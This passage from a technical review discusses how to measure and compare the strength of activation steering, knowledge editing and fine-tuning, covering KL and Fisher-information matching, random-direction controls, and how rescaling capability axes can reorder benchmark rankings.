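Steering changes the activations h to h + αv. The length of the added vector depends on v as well as α, and its effect depends partly on the length of h. Both lengths vary across layers and models. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 2B, activations get longer with depth and large coefficients do more harm in early layers.

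Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that raw coefficients can help create a false trend between model size and steerability. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models seemed easier to steer at a fixed relative depth and coefficient. However, the length of the raw steering vector ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the length of the activations, with no clear relation to model size. The trend also depended on how they measured the effect, and correcting any one of the units, the measure, or the choice of layer and coefficient removed it.

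Raj makes strengths comparable by measuring the added vector against the activations. At each layer, Raj rescales the vectors for all seven behaviors to their average length m, then divides the length of the added vector by r, the average length of the unsteered activations:

η = |α|m / r.

Suppose m is 6 at two layers, but r is 40 at the earlier layer and 120 at the later one. A coefficient of 2 adds a vector of length 12 at both layers, so η is 0.30 at the earlier layer and 0.10 at the later one. Reaching 0.30 at the later layer would take a coefficient of 6.

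Papers need to state which length they divide by when they report steering strength. In the model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59 and the activations had lengths of 244 to 391. A strength of 1 therefore means a vector about seven times as long if the unit is the length of the activation rather than the length of the steering vector.

Dividing the added vector's length by a typical activation length works best when the activation lengths at a layer are similar. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured these lengths at the last token in eight models and found that, after the first few layers, their standard deviation was at most 15 percent of the mean. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much more variation in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen. *Contrastive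 Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such variation by setting the added vector's length as a fraction of each token's own activation length.

Interventions with equal η can have very different effects. Raj steered each behavior at seven depths with η fixed at 0.20 and measured how much the other behaviors changed. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42 percent of the model's depth, but only 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other six depths.

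### Edit counts, update sizes and training steps

The simplest measure of strength for editing is the number of edits, but one edit can change the weights far more than another, as the single-edit ROME collapses of 2024 showed. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) made 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J and measured the size of each weight update Δ, treating the matrix as one long list of numbers. Some updates were much larger than the rest and formed a separate cluster. When they made edits one after another, the model collapsed after they edited a fact from that cluster.

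They traced the huge updates to an error in ROME's code. To make an edit work in different contexts, ROME averages the key over several versions of the prompt with random text added. The full formula for the update is

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where k is the averaged key and C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The code used k in some places and the key from the plain prompt, k°, in others, so it divided by kᵀC⁻¹k° instead. The correct denominator is always positive, but the mismatched one can be close to zero, which probably explains the enormous updates.

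Using the averaged key throughout made the updates orders of magnitude smaller. After 5,000 consecutive edits, GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the new fact than to the old one in 98 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for the original code. The updates still grew as edits accumulated, and the model's general ability declined, but gradually.

Papers on editing should report both the number of edits and the size of the total update, preferably divided by the size of the original weight matrix. Neither number determines the damage. In Anand's comparison, the same number of MEMIT edits did far more damage when the answers were shuffled.

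The strength of fine-tuning can be measured by the number of training steps or by the distance from the original model. Step counts are comparable only when the learning rate, batch size and optimizer match. Distance can mean the length of the total weight change or the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) derives a formula for this divergence when fine-tuning shifts the final activations slightly. The same formula shows why steering vectors of the same length can have unequal effects.

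### From length to disturbance

A model's later layers amplify some changes in its activations and nearly ignore others. Suppose a researcher adds cv to the activations, where v has length 1. If c is small, the logit of token i changes by about cuᵢ, where uᵢ is the rate at which that logit changes as the activations move along v. The earlier calculation for compressed models gives the resulting divergence:

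KL ≈ ½c² Var(u),

where the variance uses the original token probabilities p. The rates come from u = Jv, where the matrix J contains the rate of change of every logit with respect to every activation. Substituting this gives

Var(u) = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ)² = vᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jv = vᵀFv,

and so

KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv.

The matrix F is the *Fisher information*, and vᵀFv, the Fisher information in direction v, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small step in that direction. *GIF* (2026) describes Fisher information as an average squared sensitivity. Here, the sensitivity is the rate at which a token's log-probability changes along v, and the average is over the tokens the model might predict.

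KL is zero without steering and can't be negative, so its slope at zero steering must be zero. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the curvature of the later layers therefore drops out too, so J is enough.

The earlier example about the capital of Australia shows how much the direction matters. The original probabilities are 60 percent for Canberra, 30 for Sydney and 10 for Melbourne. Suppose three vectors of equal length each raise one or more logits by 1 per unit of c:

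| Logits the vector raises | Fisher information | Estimated KL at c = 0.5 | Exact KL at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.24 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| All three equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising every logit equally doesn't change the output probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The Melbourne vector would need a coefficient about 1.6 times as large to match the estimated KL of the Canberra vector.

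The differences in real models are also large. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that most of the sensitivity lay in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1 percent of the total. They also compared vectors of equal length using the square root of Fisher information. Ordinary steering vectors, made by subtracting average activations, scored 90 percent higher than random ones. Since KL depends on the square of that quantity, the steering vectors would produce roughly 3.6 times as much KL. A random vector of the same length therefore disturbs the model much less, which makes it a weak control.

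The formula is accurate for small steps. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared measured and predicted KL in 99 tests on 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio was 1.000, with a range of 0.95 to 1.22. Felicio applied the same kind of formula to weight changes, with F defined over the weights, and found it much less accurate for the largest random changes. For strong interventions, researchers should measure KL directly.

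### What matching on KL fixes

If κ is the average KL a researcher will allow on off-target prompts, and F is averaged over the same prompts, the required coefficient is

c ≈ √(2κ / vᵀFv).

Let g contain the rates at which the behavior score s changes with each activation. A small step changes the score by about c gᵀv, so at the allowed KL

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × gᵀv / √(vᵀFv).

Matching on KL fixes κ, the average disturbance to off-target predictions. It doesn't fix how much the vector changes the behavior, because gᵀv can still be large, zero or negative. It also doesn't determine whether the disturbance helps or harms the model, or which off-target prompts it affects most.

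Researchers can also fix the behavior change and compare the KL. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) looks for the direction that produces a given change with the least KL. This direction is proportional to F⁻¹g, with a small adjustment when F has no inverse. Unlike g, the most direct choice, it avoids the directions that disturb the output most. In tests that changed verb forms, an ordinary steering vector caused a median of 2.2 times as much off-target KL as this direction for the same change at early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B.

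### SteerCheck's control directions

A steering vector might change a behavior score simply by disturbing the model. To test this in SteerCheck (August 2026), Luo and colleagues used 128 pairs of examples to build a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, and compared it with 960 other vectors at about the same KL. They adjusted each vector's coefficient until the average KL over 16 tokens on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. They did not use behavior scores in this step, so they could not favor any vector by tuning its strength.

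The 960 control directions came from three families of 320. *Isotropic* directions were random, with no preferred orientation. *PCA* directions were random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. For *sign-randomized* directions, Luo and colleagues reused the original pairs but randomly chose which example in each pair to subtract from the other, then averaged the differences.

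On 128 test questions, the real vector raised the average logit difference by 4.23. To pass, it had to beat each family at a significance level of 0.01, after correction for three comparisons.

| Control family | 95th percentile of average effects | Controls that beat the real vector | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

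The vector beat the isotropic and PCA directions but narrowly failed to beat the sign-randomized ones, a test it would have passed at the more common significance level of 0.05. But the isotropic directions, which were chosen with no knowledge of the behavior, still raised the score by an average of 1.12, about a quarter of the real vector's effect.

Luo and colleagues ran a second test on the questions where the vector worked worst. It required the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects, close to the 5th percentile, to be higher for the vector than for the controls. The vector's value was −1.50, so it moved the model the wrong way by at least 1.50 on at least seven questions. It failed the test against all three families of controls, with adjusted p-values of 0.79 to 0.97. Luo and colleagues had not measured how well this test detects a real advantage, so the failure doesn't prove that the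 vector has none.

The requirements can be met. In a later experiment with more questions and slightly different sign randomization, a vector for continuing English text in French passed both tests against all three families on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### Why flipped pairs still point toward the target

Flipping signs at random usually leaves some of the target direction in the control. The flipped differences average to zero over many attempts, but any single set of coin flips is usually uneven. Suppose all 128 pairs had exactly the same difference d. With 70 heads and 58 tails, the average after flipping would be 12/128 of d. This vector is short but points in the same direction as the original, and matching on KL would scale it back to full strength. With 58 heads and 70 tails, the control would be the exact opposite of the original.

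Real pairs differ from one another, so the overlap is only partial. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and u a vector of length 1 along their true average. After random flips of n pairs, the part of the new average that lies along u has a typical size of rms(dᵢᵀu)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The whole average has a length of about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The √n cancels, so the standard deviation of the cosine between the randomized vector and the original is about

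A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

Collecting more pairs therefore doesn't reduce the overlap. For the Qwen vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions. A quarter of the sign-randomized directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that outperformed the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues found substantial overlap in all 21 combinations of model, behavior and layer that they checked.

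The test is still valid despite the overlap, but these controls were partly copies of the vector, so the fact that it fell short of four of them is poor evidence that it works only by general disturbance. Outperforming the isotropic directions also doesn't show that the vector is uniquely good. Across all three families, directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector produced 73 percent of its effect on average, though these figures come from one behavior at one layer.

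### Raj's controls

Raj ran similar comparisons for all 109 distinct nonzero settings chosen in the capability-budget experiment. For each setting, Raj used 20 random vectors of the same length, 20 *label-shuffled* vectors made by flipping pairs at random, and up to 20 random vectors with the same off-target KL. Combining Raj's results for the four models gives these figures for the controls, compared with an average gain of 12.4 points for the real vectors:

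| Control | Average gain (points) | Settings where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.1 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled, same length | 0.1 | 72% |
| Random, same KL | 0.3 | 84% |

Raj's label-shuffled vectors use nearly the same construction as SteerCheck's sign-randomized ones, yet their average effect was close to zero. The two results are compatible because shuffled vectors that point toward the target and ones that point away cancel in an average, even if both have large effects. SteerCheck measured how often an individual control beat the real vector, so controls pointing away from the target did not cancel those pointing toward it. Raj's data show signs of the same overlap between controls and real vectors, since the real vectors beat the 97.5th percentile least often when the controls were label-shuffled.

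Averaging may also explain why Raj's random vectors had almost no effect while SteerCheck's isotropic ones raised the score. Some of Raj's settings are meant to increase each behavior and others to decrease it. If random disturbance always pushed a behavior upward, it would count as a gain in the first kind of setting and a loss in the second, and much of the effect would cancel in the average. SteerCheck measured one behavior in one direction, so its effects could not cancel in this way.

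Raj's results cover four models and seven behaviors, so they are better evidence that steering vectors usually do more than disturb the model. But Raj used only 20 controls of each kind per setting, which is too few to learn much about the rare controls that nearly match the real vector. SteerCheck used 320 controls per family, which gives a much clearer picture of these rare cases, but only for a single vector.

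### What KL matching takes for granted

Two papers can both match interventions on KL but measure it differently. Raj measured it on the next token after 48 prompts about the other six behaviors, while Luo and colleagues used 16 tokens on neutral prompts. The choice of prompts can determine the result. A vector that affected only French text would have almost no KL on English prompts, so matching on those prompts would allow a very large coefficient.

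The number of tokens matters because some vectors hardly affect the next token but change later ones. Shafran and Geva add up effects over nine positions because, for most concepts, longer spans made little difference. The text that precedes each token matters too. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) estimates Fisher information on text from the original model, which it describes as an approximation because a steered model would write different text.

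A comparison at one KL level may not hold at another. Luo and colleagues found that KL grew with the square of the coefficient, as the formula predicts, but that the behavior change per unit of √κ was not constant. Researchers should therefore match vectors at several KL levels and report the prompts and number of tokens they used.

Matching on KL also assumes that equal changes in the output are equally harmful. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define damage inside the model instead, as unwanted movement along directions that represent other concepts. If x is the steered activation, their measure is

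(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. This has the same form as the KL formula but replaces F with Σ, so it gives more weight to directions in which activations are usually large. On Qwen2.5 14B, the measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. That supports it as a measure of damage, although any measure that rises with steering strength might do well on such a test.

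The two definitions can disagree sharply. Suppose vector P has a Fisher information of 4 and a value of 1 under Σ, while vector Q has a Fisher information of 1 and a value of 4 under Σ. At equal KL, Q's coefficient is twice P's, and the estimate of damage from Nguyen and colleagues' measure would be sixteen times as high for Q as for P. Only capability tests at the matched strength can show which model has lost more capability.

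## Comparing steering, editing and fine-tuning on one scale

Steering, editing and fine-tuning have no common unit of strength, so there is no direct way to tell whether a steering coefficient of 2 is a stronger or weaker intervention than 500 edits. To compare the methods, researchers have to match them on some other quantity, and the choice of quantity can determine which method looks best.

### What to hold equal

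Researchers can choose settings that produce the same behavior change and compare how much capability each one loses. Exact matches are rare, so they usually compare two settings that come close. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. Two of their settings were 1.03 points apart on the new task, but the one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches retained 9.27 points more on a suite of older abilities.

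Researchers can also set the same limit on capability loss for every method and compare the behavior. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest toxicity each steering method reached with perplexity at most 5 percent above the original model's and MMLU accuracy at most 3 percent below it. Methods held to the same limits can still lose different amounts of capability. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ordinary steering (CAA) cut the toxicity score from 18.5 to 4.5 percent but raised perplexity almost to the limit. CAST, which first decides whether an input needs steering, cut toxicity only to 14.1 percent but left perplexity and MMLU almost unchanged, so neither setting is better on both toxicity and capability.

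The size of the limit matters when frontiers cross. Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In SDFT, a copy of the model that can see the example answer guides the model as it writes its own. These are the largest gains each method made under two limits on the average loss of older abilities:

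| New task | SFT, 2-point limit | SDFT, 2-point limit | SFT, 3-point limit | SDFT, 3-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

Allowing one more point of loss changes the bar exam result from a near tie to an 11-point lead for SDFT and eliminates SFT's lead on chemistry.

Matching methods on KL divergence, as in the tests of steering vectors against random ones, ensures that each disturbs the model equally, and it works for methods of any kind. Comparing whole frontiers avoids choosing a single point and is the best option when researchers have enough compute for the runs. But a frontier shows only the best settings tried, so a method can look poor because the search over its settings was too narrow.

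### What survives a change of scale

Whether one setting dominates another depends only on the order of their scores on each axis. If one setting loses less capability than another in percentage points, it also loses less in log-odds or in any other unit that preserves the order of scores. The same is true of the behavior axis, so researchers can rescale either axis this way without changing which settings are on the frontier or whether two frontiers cross.

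The ranking of methods by capability lost per unit of behavior gained can change with the scale used to measure behavior. Suppose a behavior starts at 50 percent. Method A raises it to 70 percent and loses 2 points of capability, while method B raises it to 90 percent and loses 5. A loses 0.10 points of capability per percentage point of behavior and B loses 0.125, so A ranks better. In log-odds, A raises the behavior by 0.85 and B by 2.20. A then loses 2.36 points per unit and B loses 2.28, so B ranks better. Comparisons of slopes or areas under curves can also change, because stretching part of an axis gives that part more weight.

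Averages over several tests are just as fragile. In the invented example below, steering and LoRA change a behavior equally. The original model scores 80 percent on a four-option test and 40 percent on written math problems. Steering lowers these scores to 71 and 38 percent, and LoRA lowers them to 78 and 32. If a is the original accuracy, b the new accuracy and g the guessing rate, five common ways to express the loss are:

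| Scale | Formula | Steering: choice, math | Steering: average | LoRA: choice, math | LoRA: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | a − b | 9, 2 | 5.5 | 2, 8 | **5.0** |
| Percentage of baseline | (a − b)/a | 11.3%, 5.0% | **8.1%** | 2.5%, 20.0% | 11.3% |
| Chance-corrected | (a − b)/(a − g) | 16.4%, 5.0% | **10.7%** | 3.6%, 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Standardized | (a − b)/√(a(1 − a)) | 0.23, 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05, 0.16 | **0.11** |
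| Log-odds | log[a/(1 − a)] − log[b/(1 − b)] | 0.49, 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.12, 0.35 | **0.23** |

On all five scales, LoRA does less damage on the choice test and steering does less on the math test. But LoRA has the smaller average loss on only three of the scales, and steering has the smaller average loss on the other two.

Raw points count extra wrong answers, which is usually what a deployer cares about. Chance-corrected retention, (b − g)/(a − g), estimates how much of the original knowledge is left, but it becomes unstable when the original model barely beats guessing. The percentage of baseline is a poor choice for multiple-choice tests because it treats lucky guesses as ability. Standardized effects depend on the choice of standard deviation. The table uses the standard deviation of the original model's right and wrong marks, and dividing by the standard error instead would make the same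 loss look larger on a longer test. Log-odds magnify changes near 0 and 100 percent. Readers can do these conversions themselves if a paper reports every accuracy before and after the intervention.

Converting an axis to another scale is guaranteed to preserve dominance only if researchers apply the same conversion to both methods and apply it to the finished axis. Dividing each method's score by a different baseline violates the first condition. If the axis is an average of several tests, rescaling those tests before averaging can reorder the settings and change which ones dominate.

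The problem also arises with real results. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) turns steering vectors into weight edits and summarizes each version of the method by multiplying its behavior score by its average accuracy. On Llama 2 7B, the full method refused 88.2 percent of harmful requests and averaged 28.0 percent on three capability tests, for a product of 24.7. A variant that responds to different inputs refused 66.4 percent and averaged 34.4 percent, for a product of 22.8. Two of the tests are multiple-choice, with five options in CommonsenseQA and four in CodeMMLU. Correcting those scores for guessing, and counting any score below chance as zero, changes the products to 14.7 for the full method and 15.0 for the variant, which puts the variant slightly ahead.

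Sun and colleagues score how well a variant shortens reasoning by dividing the length their full method produced by the length the variant produced, and capping the result at 1. Their full method therefore always gets the top score of 1. One variant shortened Qwen3 4B's reasoning to 3,266 tokens, compared with 3,467 for the full method, but still scored 1. Most variants' scores would also change if the full method improved, even though the variants stayed the same.

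### One formula for three kinds of intervention

A common formula makes some of these comparisons easier. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from the basic operation inside a model's layers, h′ = Wh + b, where h is the input, W a weight matrix and b a fixed vector called the bias. An intervention of strength α changes this to

h′ = (W + αΔW)h + (b + αΔb),

so it adds α(ΔWh + Δb) to the layer's output. The kinds of intervention differ only in what they put into ΔW and Δb:

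| Intervention | What it changes | Amount added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Δb only | αΔb |
| LoRA | ΔW = BA, the product of two thin matrices | αBAh |
| Local weight fine-tuning | ΔW and Δb, without the low-rank limit | α(ΔWh + Δb) |

A steering vector adds the same vector at every token, while the effect of a weight change depends on h. ROME's update also fits the formula, since it is a ΔW built from one key and one value. *Steer2Edit* turns a steering vector v into a weight edit, ΔW = λvkᵀ, which adds v in an amount λkᵀh that varies with the input. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) similarly describes editing certain weight columns as adding a steering vector that a neuron switches on.

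With this formula, researchers can train a LoRA once and trace a whole curve by multiplying its update by factors such as 0.5 or 2. But halving a finished update doesn't produce the same model as training for half as long. The formula also describes a change at a single layer. When fine-tuning changes many layers, each change alters the inputs to later layers, so the effects don't simply add up. Xu and colleagues tested interventions at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

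### Preference and utility log-odds

Xu and colleagues also propose a common pair of axes. *Preference* is the model's leaning toward the target concept, and *utility* is its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer of either kind. To measure them, they take a question q with two opposite reference answers, such as a glowing restaurant review A⁺ and a scathing one A⁻. They assume that

P(A⁺ | q) = Uπ and P(A⁻ | q) = U(1 − π),

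where U is the probability of a valid answer and π is the preference for the positive one. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels U:

preference log-odds = log[π/(1 − π)] = log P(A⁺ | q) − log P(A⁻ | q).

Adding the equations cancels π instead and leaves U = P(A⁺ | q) + P(A⁻ | q), so

utility log-odds = log[U/(1 − U)].

The curves had similar shapes for steering, LoRA and local weight changes. Preference rose nearly linearly at small strengths, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both the positive and negative directions before leveling off, though a weak intervention sometimes raised it.

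Xu and colleagues fitted formulas to these curves and usually explained more than 95 percent of the variation, but the formulas have eight or nine adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier to achieve. A harder test is to fit a curve on one set of questions and use it to predict results on another. For preference on AxBench concepts, the steering curves predicted fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.80. All four curves for local weight changes and three of the four for LoRA did worse than guessing the new questions' average, and the lowest R² was −12.03. The test set had only eight questions per concept, which may explain some of the failures. Still, the shared shape does not provide a formula for converting the strength of one method into that of another.

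The assumption that preference and utility are independent is also doubtful. The equations require both reference answers to be equally likely apart from the model's preference. If the positive answer is more likely because it is better written, that difference in likelihood counts as preference. Subtracting the original model's score would cancel a constant difference, but an intervention that changes the model's style could also change the difference.

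The two measures are also arithmetically linked. Suppose both answers start with the same tiny probability. Making only the positive answer ten times as likely raises the utility log-odds by log(11/2), or 1.7. Eliminating only the negative answer lowers them by at most log 2, or 0.7, however far preference moves. Utility can therefore rise just because the model has learned to favor one particular text.

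The larger problem is that U covers only two texts. If each token of a 20-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. Two such answers give a U of about two in a million, even if everything the model writes is a good review. U also falls if the model starts expressing the same opinions in different words, because good paraphrases count as failures. The problem mostly disappears for yes-or-no questions, where two answers cover nearly every valid response.

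When the reference answers differ in length, Xu and colleagues sometimes use the average loss per token, so the utility measure U is no longer a probability. If both answers average 0.5 nats per token, for example, U is 1.21 and its log-odds are undefined. U is a form of perplexity on two short texts and has the same weaknesses.

They also had the models write freely and graded the text with AxBench's combined score, which runs from 0 to 2. On Gemma, the three kinds of intervention scored between 1.45 and 1.52 with ordinary imitation training, and between 1.56 and 1.65 with RePS, a training objective that rewards preferring the positive answer. The training objective therefore mattered about as much as the kind of intervention. On Qwen, steering vectors clearly led under both objectives. These scores come from 80 prompts per model, so the small gaps on Gemma mean little.

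### Twenty-three methods on eleven measures

The broadest comparison is SteerScope, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used to test 23 methods on two Gemma models. Its capability axis combines eleven measures:

- a judge's grades for relevance and fluency
- scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MATH and IFEval
- two measures of social bias
- the success rate of jailbreaks and the rate of wrongly refused requests

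Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each measure by the range of its scale, which is 2 for the judge's grades and 1 for everything else, and then take the unweighted average. A composite of 0.10 means that the measures got worse by an average of a tenth of their ranges.

With the ranges fixed in advance, adding another method doesn't change the other methods' scores, as it could if the best method were set to 0 and the worst to 1. But the full range can be a poor scale for comparing losses. If MMLU accuracy falls from 55 percent to the guessing rate of 25 percent, the composite rises by only 0.027. A complete loss of fluency raises it by 0.091, more than three times as much.

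Every steering method that beat prompting on the target concept had a larger composite loss, but some did better than prompting on individual capability measures. The table shows part of the comparison, which used English prompts on 50 concepts. DiffMean is the basic method of subtracting average activations, and A-PSR learns a vector for every layer and varies its strength from token to token. All figures are changes on a 0-to-2 scale.

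| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

On these three measures, prompting dominates DiffMean on both models and LoRA on the larger one. It does not dominate A-PSR, which expresses the concept more strongly but does more damage. AxBench's combined score would rank A-PSR first on both models and hide this trade-off. Yang and colleagues report prompting and LoRA at only one strength each, so LoRA might have done better if they had scaled its update up or down.

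They also tested whether the result depended on weighting the eleven measures equally, by drawing a million random sets of weights. When the weights were drawn uniformly, prompting was not dominated by any other setting in more than 99.8 percent of draws on each model. When the draws favored weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 percent on the smaller model and 92 percent on the larger. Dividing a measure by a different range has the same effect as changing its weight, so this test largely resolves the concern about ranges too. It doesn't cover log-odds, which would stretch some parts of a scale more than others. A developer who cares about only one or two of the measures might still find a steering method that beats prompting on both axes.

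### Concentrated and diffuse damage

Like any broad average, SteerScope's composite tends to favor methods whose damage is concentrated. A 40 percent loss on one of its eleven measures lowers it less than a 5 percent loss on all of them. This bias probably helps some kinds of intervention more than others. Much of the damage from a ROME edit should stay close to the edited subject, while an ordinary steering vector changes every token and is more likely to do a little damage everywhere. A broad benchmark would then favor the edit and a probe of neighboring facts would favor the vector, so a fair comparison needs both.

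Few direct comparisons include factual editing. Anand's experiment comes close, applying the same 1,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LoRA, but it does not include steering. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests editing methods and LoRA on moral judgments. Two of its editors, SERAC and IKE, do not change the original weights. SERAC sends relevant questions to a second model, so its side effects depend largely on how accurately it identifies those questions.

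Sun and colleagues compared steering, weight edits and two kinds of fine-tuning on the same plots, but the goals were behaviors such as refusal and truthfulness, not new facts. Full fine-tuning made the models refuse more harmful requests but often damaged their other abilities, especially in Mistral 7B. A rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, changed almost nothing. This may be because of how Sun and colleagues trained it, since the LoRAs that Xu and colleagues trained changed behavior about as much as their steering vectors did.

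*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) instead compares a steering method called SKOP with a LoRA, using the same number of examples for each to make Llama 3.1 8B more truthful. SKOP changed the behavior more and kept general ability close to the original, while the LoRA lost more ability as the number of examples grew. This comparison is useful to someone with only a few examples, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare at an equal behavior change.

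Steering, editing and fine-tuning are difficult to compare on facts because a single steering vector adds the same change whatever the subject, which makes it poorly suited to teaching a thousand unrelated facts. Behaviors such as politeness are a poor fit for editing, which requires a specific answer to insert. Researchers could compare all three methods on a narrow goal that each can reach, such as changing a model's answers about one person. They would need to score the behavior the same way for all three and test both neighboring facts and general abilities.

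### Learning and forgetting curves

Fine-tuning research has its own behavior–capability curve, which plots accuracy on a new task against accuracy on old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models at different settings to compare the frontiers of SFT and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it writes itself. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning learned new tasks in math, science and tool use with almost no loss on six benchmarks of older tasks. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks only with much larger losses on those benchmarks.

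Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. KL explained 96 percent of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. In the small experiment, they constructed correct training labels that kept KL as low as possible. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. The gap in forgetting between the two methods may therefore depend heavily on the example answers that SFT imitates.

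*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning. In its runs, SFT usually needed a high learning rate to do well on the new task. A lower rate reduced forgetting but couldn't reach the same accuracy, even with more training. Joshi and colleagues reran the paper's most severe case, training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched the gain from reinforcement learning and lost essentially nothing on the older tests. As with the reversal between LoRA and full fine-tuning, a wider search changed the ranking. This makes the frontiers in *RL's Razor* less certain but doesn't overturn them, since they come from a smaller model and a different set of runs.

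How researchers pick a point on the curve matters as much as the method. In Joshi and colleagues' chemistry experiments, the SFT setting with the highest chemistry score gained 2.2 more points than a setting chosen for both learning and retention, but lost 7.1 more points of older ability. Their preferred rule is to maximize the gain on the new task minus the average loss on nine older abilities. The rule weights the gain and the average loss equally, so one extra point on the new task makes up for a nine-point fall in a single older ability. On the bar exam, the rule selected an SFT setting that gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. A 2-point limit on losses would have limited the gain to 7.3 points.

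Most of the forgetting showed up in tests where the model had to write code, math solutions or responses to harmful requests. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA stayed fairly stable, even at learning rates that ruined the model's written answers. If Joshi and colleagues had measured old abilities only with those four tests, the curves would have looked nearly flat, and the highest learning rates would have seemed much safer than they were.
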